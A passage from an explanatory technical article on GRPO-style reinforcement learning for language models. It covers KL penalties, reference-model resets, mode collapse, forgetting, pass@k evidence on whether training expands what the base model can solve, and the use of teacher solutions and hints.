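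The corrected gradient is exact for the tokens at the sampled positions, but it leaves out how an early token changes the positions the policy reaches later. The gradient of a penalty on whole responses would have to include that effect.

### Replacing the reference model

Replacing the reference model with the latest policy, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps for R1, resets the measured distance to zero. The policy can then move away again, with the KL penalty starting from zero.

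Suppose training reaches the optimum before each replacement of the reference model. With a 0/1 reward, each period multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, so $m$ periods multiply them by $e^{m/\beta}$, the same as training once with a coefficient of $\beta/m$. At $\beta=1$, one period raises a success rate of 1% to 2.7%, and five periods raise it to 60%, which matches the earlier table's figure for a fixed reference model and $\beta=0.2$.

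The penalty can miss most of this movement. In the five-period example, the policy never gets more than 0.13 nats from its current reference model, and the five distances add up to 0.31 nats, but the policy is 2.09 nats from the starting model. A trainer who watches only the reported KL would think the policy hardly moves, so measuring total drift requires a saved copy of the starting model.

A run of 10,400 steps, the length of R1-Zero's, contains 26 periods of 400 steps. At $\beta=0.001$, the penalty was already too small to limit the optimum, so replacing the reference model makes little difference to the policy such a run could reach. It affects training speed more, because the penalty pulls the policy back towards an old reference model and away from what it has learned since. Shah and colleagues note that regular replacement can close the performance gap between runs with and without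 a penalty. NVIDIA's ProRL, a long training run for a small model, also combined a KL penalty with periodic replacement. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) instead uses a moving average of past policies as the reference model, so that it follows the policy gradually rather than changing abruptly.

### Keeping the penalty or dropping it

DAPO removed the penalty. Its argument is that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without taking it far from where it began, whereas a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move a long way. The Dr. GRPO researchers also left out the penalty, because their verifier was rule-based. (With a learned reward model the penalty has a further purpose, which is to keep the policy near responses that the reward model can judge.)

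*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best KL penalty strength varied by domain, and that performance in mathematics could improve with a weak penalty or none. It gives no scores for the comparison, so it is unclear how much the penalty reduced performance. Shah and colleagues do report results for different strengths, and found that larger coefficients, from 0.05 up to 1, gave lower accuracy.

In Ring-Zero, Tang and colleagues kept the KL penalty in the first stage of reinforcement learning and removed it in the second. In the first stage, the penalty against a frozen reference model limited the drift caused by amplifying the base model's rare tokens. Between the stages, they fine-tuned the base model on the shortest correct responses from the first-stage policy. This gave the second stage a strong starting point, and they judged that a penalty would then only restrict exploration. In their earlier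 test on a smaller model, the reward crashed without a penalty, which supports using one in the first stage.

The most dramatic evidence for the penalty comes from *Target Policy Optimization*, in which Kaddour (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on sequence tasks that rewarded only completely correct outputs. GRPO sampled eight rollouts per prompt and reused them for several passes of updates. The table shows the share of outputs with at least one mistake.

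| Sequence length | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO without |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

However, this penalty measured distance from the policy that had just produced the rollouts, because a model trained from scratch has no useful starting model to stay near. It limited movement within one round of sampling, much as clipping does. The experiment is good evidence that GRPO can need more restraint than clipping provides when it reuses samples, but it doesn't test a penalty on distance from a model thousands of steps earlier.

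When Kaddour also removed uniform groups from the update, in a version of the task with sequences of length 8 and groups of 32, the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Uniform groups have no reward signal, but on later passes their penalty pulls the policy back towards the samples. Dynamic sampling removes this pull by discarding the groups, which may matter little when $\beta$ is near zero but a great deal when the penalty is keeping training stable.

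A KL penalty towards an older model can also stabilise training. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rollouts from policies that were 5, 10 or 20 updates out of date. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a coefficient of 0.005, with the initial model as the reference, kept it stable when the estimator was $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss.

These results suggest that the penalty is mainly useful for stability. It is worth keeping when samples are stale, when the update amplifies rare tokens, or when the policy starts from a base model. There is less reason to keep it with fresh samples, a reliable verifier and a strong initial policy. This does not conflict with the formula for the optimum, because a coefficient of 0.001 hardly changes the optimal policy but can still counteract noise and drift during training, particularly on tokens where the reward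 gives no consistent signal.

### Does the penalty cause mode collapse?

Mode collapse occurs when a policy concentrates on one kind of answer even though others are equally good. One explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL is often called "mode-seeking" because a policy that ignores part of the reference distribution is penalised only for concentrating on the rest. Forward KL is "mass-covering" because it heavily penalises a policy for dropping anything that the reference model produces. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to methods that minimise reverse KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) recommends forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, on problems where the model should retain its abilities.

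GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reject this explanation. The familiar contrast arises when the fitted distribution is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match several peaks under either divergence. What matters is whether the target itself has several. Under reverse KL, the optimal probabilities of any two responses satisfy

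$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta=0.001$ the better one becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A minor bonus for format or length could therefore eliminate a good alternative.

If both rewards are 1, the last term disappears and the two responses keep their original ratio, whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method in 0.9% of attempts and by a rare one in 0.1%. When the optimal policy succeeds almost every time, it uses the common method about 90% of the time and the rare one about 10%. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of the objective when the imbalance is large, because it never promotes the rarer method relative to the common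 one. With 0/1 rewards, though, the objective is designed to preserve an imbalance that already existed, and saying so would be more accurate than the paper's title.

A run that loses the rare method altogether must therefore have departed from this optimum, and the penalty does little to prevent that. Going from 90% to 100% on the common method adds 0.11 nats of divergence beyond what success already required, which lowers the penalised reward by 0.004 at $\beta=0.04$. Random differences in which correct responses get sampled could easily outweigh that. Variety can also be lost without a KL penalty. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) studies this loss with $\beta$ set to zero throughout, and the entropy collapse in the experiments by Cui and colleagues also occurred without a KL term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the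 collapse to maximising expected reward.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by treating whole strategies as the options. It proves that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best by enough relative to $\beta$, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy. For example, if one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and another 85%, the gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds between them by $e^{50}$, about $5\times10^{21}$, at $\beta=0.001$. The theorem also covers Jensen–Shannon penalties.

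The response-level formula gives a very different answer for the same two methods. It shifts probability from wrong responses to right ones within each method, so the ratio between the methods changes only by a factor of 90/85. Which answer applies depends on what the policy can learn to control. Both methods can survive if the policy can learn to favour the attempts that will succeed within each method. If it can learn only how often to use each method, the better one takes over, and this case is probably closer to the truth early in training.

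GRPO's usual KL estimator follows forward-KL gradients, so GRPO is also a poor example of the supposed harm from reverse KL. Variety has still declined in GRPO runs. Direct comparisons don't clearly favour forward KL for accuracy either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for its method on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept entropy too high for mathematics.

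GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Among responses above a quality threshold, they give a bonus to those that are less likely under the reference model. In the example with two methods, if each method is treated as a single response, the rarer one would get a bonus of $0.04\times\ln 9$, or about 0.09, and the optimum would use both equally. The changed reward improved quality and variety for language models and for models that generate chemical structures, with either direction of KL. However, it can only balance solutions that the policy samples.

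### KL divergence and forgetting

The penalty might also protect abilities that the current training data doesn't exercise. Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and tool use, training a 3-billion-parameter model many times with different settings. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept much more of their earlier performance on unrelated benchmarks, even though the GRPO runs had no KL penalty.

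The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the original model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the total change in the network's weights explained 34%. For language models, the KL explained 71%.

The classification task had many equally correct ways to label each image, so the researchers could calculate which labelling was closest to the original model. Supervised training on that labelling caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training only on the model's own correct responses worked about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it samples from the policy, which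 leads it to solutions close to the original model. They call this principle RL's Razor.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the result through mode-seeking, which lets the policy shift towards a new high-reward behaviour without disturbing old ones. This is compatible with mode collapse, because a policy can lose all but one way of solving a mathematics problem and still answer history questions as well as before.

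Later tests found a weaker relation between KL and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), GRPO again stayed closer to the starting model and forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation between KL and forgetting across all models and methods was only 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and an often negative correlation on another, though it had just six data points for each combination of model and task. KL on the new task seems to be a useful warning sign of forgetting, but not a reliable predictor.

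Even a strong correlation wouldn't establish that adding a penalty helps. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) removed the KL term from GRPO and found no change larger than the reported uncertainty. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on a sequence of recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Models trained with GRPO forgot earlier tasks substantially, and the KL penalty slowed learning on new tasks without reducing the forgetting.

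Their explanation is that the penalty looks at the wrong prompts. GRPO measures distance on the current task, whereas forgetting comes from changes in behaviour on earlier ones. They prove that the loss of expected reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D},$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum response length in tokens, and $\bar D$ is the average KL per token on the old task's prompts. With a 0/1 reward and responses of 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.0001 nats guarantees a loss of no more than 22 percentage points. At 0.002 nats, the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing. A small KL on mathematics prompts gives no such guarantee for medical questions unless the two sets of prompts are similar.

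Measuring the right distance requires prompts from earlier tasks, which developers may no longer have. Luo and colleagues instead identify the parameters that moved most during earlier training and penalise further changes to them. This reduced forgetting at three model sizes, and the models still learned new tasks.

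## Whether training goes beyond what the starting model can produce

Models trained with GRPO give more correct answers than their starting models, but researchers disagree about why. Some think training teaches the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Others think it only makes the model more reliable at producing solutions it already found occasionally. If the second explanation is right, improvement stops once the model reliably solves every problem the starting model could sometimes solve, because training has nothing left to reinforce.

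### The argument for a bound

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An update reinforces only responses that training has sampled.
2. Every sample comes from the current policy.
3. The policy begins as the starting model.
4. Training therefore only makes more likely what the starting model could already produce.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They add that the space of possible responses is so large that a sample that departs from the patterns learned in pretraining will most likely be invalid and score low. Updates then push the policy back towards those patterns.

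The first premise is only roughly true, since shared parameters let an update change the probability of responses that nobody sampled.

The conclusion depends on what "could already produce" means. A language model computes its next-token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. The starting model could therefore produce any text at all, including proofs that nobody has found yet. Read this way, the conclusion is true but rules nothing out. (Truncated sampling does set some probabilities to zero, but that is a choice of the sampler.)

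The conclusion rules something out only if it is about the starting model's effective support. But that version does not follow from the premises, because the policy changes after every round, and a response outside the starting model's effective support can be inside a later policy's.

Suppose a solution needs four unusual steps, and the starting model takes each of them 5% of the time. It produces the whole solution about once in 160,000 attempts, so a group of 16 has a 0.01% chance of including it. Problems that need only one of the steps give a training signal, since 56% of their groups contain a success. If training on those problems raises the probability of each step to 50%, the model produces the full solution once in 16 attempts, and 64% of groups include it.

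Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Invisible Leash* that this kind of composition explains some of the cases in which training did reach new answers. Colouring a graph, for example, takes many small assignments that the model can often make individually but rarely gets right all at once. They didn't test this hypothesis separately. Whether such a solution counts as new depends partly on the definition, since the starting model could produce each step but not the complete solution within a normal sampling budget.

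### The formal version

Wu and colleagues also give the bound a precise form. For one prompt, let $c$ be the starting model's probability of a correct response and $\rho$ a higher target. Among all distributions that reach the target, and that give zero probability to anything the starting model gives zero, they look for the one with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. The solution is the same reweighting that maximises the KL-penalised objective with a 0/1 reward:

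$$\pi(y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\rho}{c}\,q(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\rho}{1-c}\,q(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect,}\end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the starting model's distribution. If training raises success from 0.1% to 50%, every correct response becomes 500 times as likely. One that had a probability of one in a million now has one in 2,000. A response with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero.

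This is less restrictive than it sounds. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k cannot fall for any $k$, because the probability of success never falls. Rare solutions become accessible in practice. So if a trained model solves fewer problems than its starting model when both get many attempts, training must have departed from the formula. Whether this happens in real runs is an empirical question.

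### Many attempts from the starting model

Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing starting models with their trained versions at large $k$. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, along with versions that another group had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. They drew 128 samples per problem on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others.

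The trained models scored higher than the starting models at $k=1$ on every benchmark, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$. Two stronger trained models, including the one from *DAPO*, were nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 at $k=1$ but lost that lead as $k$ rose. The same pattern appeared in programming and visual mathematics.

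The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with 8 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

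| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | Test problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell by about 3 points. The drop in pass@256 was larger on the test problems and grew with longer training. At step 150 it was less than one point, and three of the five other algorithms tested matched or slightly exceeded the starting model.

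Raising the group size from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k at large $k$, but the starting model still scored higher. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128, so it didn't help preserve variety.

To examine the reasoning itself, Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems and measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the starting model. Their measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the starting model's own responses. From this and the pass@k results, they conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the starting model's distribution. Two problems are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the token-replacement experiment below shows a further weakness in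 using perplexity.

### ProRL, question by question

The main proposed counterexample was ProRL, NVIDIA's long GRPO run on a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. NVIDIA reported that the training expanded the set of problems the model could solve.

Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's released models against the starting model on 3,404 questions, mostly with 1,024 to 8,192 attempts each. They counted a question as solved if a model succeeded at least once. For the second ProRL release, both models solved 2,388 questions and neither solved 793. The trained model alone solved 48, mostly outside mathematics, and the starting model alone solved 175. Losses also exceeded gains in all seven other comparisons, although the numbers were small for the 14-billion-parameter models, such as 16 gained and 23 lost.

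Some of the largest differences come from Reasoning Gym. The table shows the percentage of questions solved by the first ProRL release and by its starting model.

| Task | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 1 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100.0 |
| Boxnet | 1 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| | 16,384 | 34.5 | 49.2 |
| Family relationships | 1 | 14.0 | 84.0 |
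| | 1,024 | 100.0 | 88.0 |

Given enough tries, the starting model could solve nine tenths of the graph colouring questions, although a test with one attempt makes the skill look new. Boxnet is a better candidate for real expansion, because ProRL still led by about 15 points after 16,384 attempts. On family relationships, training made the model far more reliable, but it also lost the ability to solve some questions.

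Formatting accounts for part of the apparent expansion. The starting model often gave its answers in a form that the Reasoning Gym checker didn't expect, whereas the ProRL model had been trained on that benchmark's tasks. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker accept equivalent forms before comparing the two models. People don't usually count learning a format as a new reasoning ability. BroRL's higher scores with 512 rollouts don't settle whether training expands what the model can produce, because a score can rise just because the model solves the same problems more reliably.

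### An early expansion and a later narrowing

Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues mostly compare the beginning of training with the end, whereas Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1024 during the early part of their trillion-parameter Ring-Zero run. It rose, then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a discovery phase, in which training unlocks reasoning that pretraining had left dormant, followed by a sharpening phase.

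The result is evidence against the view that training only sharpens the starting model. But the paper also describes the knowledge from pretraining as a rigid upper bound on reinforcement learning. The plateau is consistent with such a bound but doesn't establish it, because the training problems or, as in *BroRL*, the settings of the run can also cause a plateau.

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) found a similar rise, followed by a fall, in a much smaller setting. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure both whether a model finds any solution and what share of all solutions it finds. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. Solution coverage is the average percentage of valid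 solutions that appeared in 320 samples.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| Step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| Step 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| Step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

At $k=256$, the final policy solved more problems than the starting model but far fewer than the policy at step 50, so whether this run expanded or narrowed the model depends on which of the two is the baseline. Much of the early gain probably came from better formatting, because fewer than 3% of the starting model's outputs were in a valid format. A separate series of GRPO checkpoints also narrowed between steps 25 and 450, with solution coverage falling from 46.7% to 26.8% while pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9%.

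Zhou and Li then asked where in a response the solutions were lost. They grouped solutions by their opening, the first number and first operation. The probability of solving a puzzle through a given opening is the probability of choosing that opening times the probability of completing the solution from there, so a drop in either could explain the loss.

PPO training mainly changed the policy's choice of opening. For valid solutions written out by the program, the policy's log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token up to the first operation and by only 0.28 per token afterwards. A drop of 4.50 nats makes a token about 90 times less likely. When the researchers supplied an opening such as "4 ×", the final policy completed a valid solution 21.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the policy at step 50. From 28 openings that it had never used in 320 free samples, the final policy completed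 52.9% of attempts, about the same as the step-50 policy.

So the narrowed policy could still use the skill but no longer did. A trained model that fails a problem in every attempt may still be able to solve it from a different first step, and we should read the losses at large $k$ with that in mind. The researchers recovered some of the variety by blending a few of the final model's layers with those from step 50, which raised solution coverage from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering pass@1.

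The narrowing also occurred in ordinary mathematics, but it wasn't universal. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the entropy of the first calculation fell during training by 30% and 41% respectively, and pass@64 hardly changed. In OLMo-3, which had already had supervised and preference training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while entropy fell only modestly. Sixty-four attempts may be too few to reveal a crossover, but the OLMo-3 result is evidence that accuracy and coverage can rise together.

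### Replacing 4% of the tokens

Another way to find out what training added is to insert some of the trained model's token choices into the starting model's responses. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. At each position, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If the tokens matched, the starting model sampled as usual. If they differed, the researchers added the trained model's token to the response and continued generating from there.

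The models disagreed at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the starting model's pass@1 was 10.0% and the trained model's was 19.3%. The combination reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. A larger run gave these results:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Starting model with replacements | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

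At $k=256$, the trained model no longer led the starting model, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. The combination scored about 6 points higher than either. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but the interval for its lead over the starting model just included zero. An 8-billion-parameter pair showed a similar pattern. The comparison is based on the number of attempts and doesn't account for compute, although the combination runs both models at every step.

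Responses averaged more than 6,200 tokens each, so replacing four per cent of the tokens meant roughly 250 replacements per response. The replacements also changed the surrounding text, nearly doubling the length of the starting model's responses. Forcing the starting model to open with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. Imitating the trained model's other visible habits didn't work. A rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed places cut pass@1 to 4.5%, so the benefit seems to depend on choosing the right token at the right place.

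This sparsity weakens the argument from perplexity. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens contains five decisive tokens to which the starting model gives a probability of 1% each, while the trained model is nearly certain of them. Those five tokens make the response about ten billion times less likely under the starting model, but they raise its perplexity by only 2.3%. A response can therefore have ordinary perplexity even if the starting model would almost never complete it.

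Zhang and colleagues also tested literal sharpening by sampling from the starting model's distribution raised to the fourth power, which makes its most likely responses even more likely. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. The test isn't conclusive, because sampling from such a distribution is difficult and many more of the long responses ended without an answer. The result still fits the formula in *The Invisible Leash*, in which training raises the probability of correct responses specifically, however unlikely they were at first.

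The experiment shows that a trained model's own pass@256 can understate the value of what it learned. As the researchers say, the results do not establish that the trained model discovered reasoning unavailable to the starting model.

### What pass@k can measure

Most of this debate rests on pass@k. In practice, researchers draw $n$ samples for a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

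$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random selection of $k$ of the samples contains a success. When $k=n$, this is simply 1 or 0 for each problem. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each curve, so the right-hand ends of their curves, where the starting models are furthest ahead, are also the noisiest points.

The most obvious objection is that some correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Guessing also favours the model whose answers vary more, which is usually the starting model. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the entropy of final answers was 1.30 nats for ProRL's starting model and 0.66 nats for ProRL.

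Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing doesn't explain most of the starting models' success. The programming results also support this, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

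The choice of $k$, the number of attempts per problem, can determine whether training appears to expand what a model can solve. On Reasoning Gym's dice problems, ProRL's starting model solved none in 4 attempts, 48% in 1,024 and all of them in 8,192. The trained model solved them all within 32. A comparison at 1,024 attempts would therefore suggest that training had roughly doubled the number of solvable problems, while one at 8,192 would show no expansion. No finite $k$ can prove that a problem is out of reach. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is 31% after 8 failures and about one in 2,700 after 8,192.

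Yue et al., Wu et al. and Zhang et al. all tested at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. As in the earlier example with three tokens, these settings can remove even a token with a probability of 9%. A policy sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation, as is common in training, could still choose that token. The tests therefore exclude part of the starting model's distribution that GRPO could have drawn on, so a problem that the starting model fails in every test sample may still have been within its reach during training.

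Low temperature might also have put the trained models at a disadvantage, because their entropy is already lower. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. This helped slightly at large $k$, but the starting model remained ahead, so lost entropy explains only part of the gap.

A gain in pass@1 can come partly from finishing more often, because a response that runs out of tokens counts as a failure. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models, all of which already wrote long chains of reasoning. It divided each gain in pass@1 into finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had answered wrongly in all of 8 finished attempts. It subtracted the reverse case from this last part, so that chance successes would tend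 to cancel. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. With enough tokens, most of the gain came from being right more often. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets.

Eight attempts are far too few to show that the starting model can't solve a problem, so this method is likely to overstate the number of new solutions. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% still counted as newly solved after Yang resampled them or read the solutions.

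Given 1,024 attempts, many starting models already solve nearly every problem in MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which leaves trained models almost nothing new to solve. Some starting models may also have seen the problems and their solutions during pretraining, so their success at large $k$ could reflect memory more than reasoning.

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built the *MATH-Beyond* benchmark to avoid both difficulties. They started with 53,682 high-school competition problems, left out a large collection that was in Qwen models' pretraining data, and kept problems whose answers a stronger model could reproduce. They then ran a range of models with up to 8 billion parameters on the remaining problems, with 1,024 attempts per model on each problem. The benchmark contains the 181 problems that at least one model failed every time, including 41 that all eleven starting models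 failed every time. The main measure for a model trained from one of these starting models is the expansion rate, the share of problems the starting model failed that the trained model can solve.

ProRL's model and two others trained with reinforcement learning did poorly even with 1,024 attempts, although the selection method should have made them look better than they were. A starting model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and a fresh set of 1,024 attempts would then succeed at least once 64% of the time without any training. Chance alone should therefore have produced some apparent expansion. The poor results are good evidence that these training recipes rarely took small models far beyond their starting point, but they don't show that reinforcement learning can't do so. The problems weren't beyond small models in general, since Mayilvahanan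 and colleagues found that the newer Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, did better.

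## Bringing in solutions the model does not sample

If the policy solves a problem only once in a million attempts, larger groups and a better division of the sampling budget hardly help. Training can instead use some solutions written by a teacher, hints that supply part of a solution, or rollouts from a smaller model. The policy can also restart from the middle of its own failed attempts.

### Expert responses in the group

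The most direct method replaces one rollout in the group with a correct solution from a person or a stronger model. If the other seven rollouts in a group of 8 fail, the correct solution gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, whereas all advantages would be zero if all eight rollouts had failed.

The difficulty is the probability ratio, which compares the current policy with whatever produced the text. Suppose an expert model gave a decisive token a probability of 90%, while the policy gives it 0.1%. The trainer can handle the ratio in three ways:

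- Dividing by the expert's probability gives a ratio of 0.0011, so this token counts about a nine-hundredth as much as one that the policy sampled itself. That is statistically correct, because the policy would hardly ever have written it, but it removes almost all of the lesson.
- Dividing by the policy's own earlier probability gives a ratio of 1, so the token starts with full weight. With a clip range of 0.2, clipping then stops the upward push at 0.12%.
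- Leaving out the ratio lets the token keep rising, but it biases the update. The expert solution counts as an eighth of the policy's output when its real share is close to zero, and training becomes largely imitation.

For human-written solutions, the trainer can't divide by the expert's probability at all, because nobody knows it.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that using expert solutions as off-policy training data destabilised reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the solutions beforehand for many passes made the model memorise them and lose variety, while stopping early left it unable to write reliably in either its own style or the experts'. Raising the upper clip limit made entropy grow sharply without making more hard problems solvable.

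### Teacher solutions at the edge of ability

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps imitation and reinforcement learning in separate stages. Teacher text never enters a GRPO group, so it needs no importance-sampling ratio.

Each of their three rounds begins with a search for problems the current model can barely solve or can't solve. The model gets 256 attempts at each of 1,948 training problems, with three random seeds, and the researchers record when the first success appears. They call a problem "Frontier" if the first success comes after 33 to 256 attempts on average, and "Beyond" if 256 attempts aren't enough. A teacher model then writes solutions to a few problems near the lower edge of each category. Each solution includes a check halfway through and a look at an alternative method.

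The researchers fine-tune the model on these solutions and then run ordinary GRPO. They choose a range of difficulty that includes hard problems but also enough solvable ones to produce mixed groups. They use only 20 to 43 solutions per round and 60 to 103 over the whole run, but one search for where to use them can take up to 1.5 million responses, more than a quarter of the number in R1-Zero's entire run.

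The table shows pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

Across the five models, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But for Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR scored higher on two of the three benchmarks. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem changes its score by 3.3 points.

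Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. The last model in the table, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 in 256 attempts. In tests by Lu and colleagues, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.8% on the same problems in one attempt. Many of the failures in the curriculum study may therefore have come from token limits or answer formats, which a few dozen worked examples could correct without teaching new mathematics.

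Cai and colleagues also report no run with the teacher's solutions alone, so it is unclear how much GRPO contributed. Their result supports adding a little outside text when ordinary training narrows what a model can solve, but it gives much weaker support to the paper's title, which credits reinforcement learning with the expansion.

### Hints in the prompt

Qu and colleagues' method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), puts the beginning of a human-written solution in the prompt and tells the policy to continue from there. The policy therefore writes every token it learns from. The ratio of new to old probabilities starts at 1 because both are conditional on the hinted prompt.

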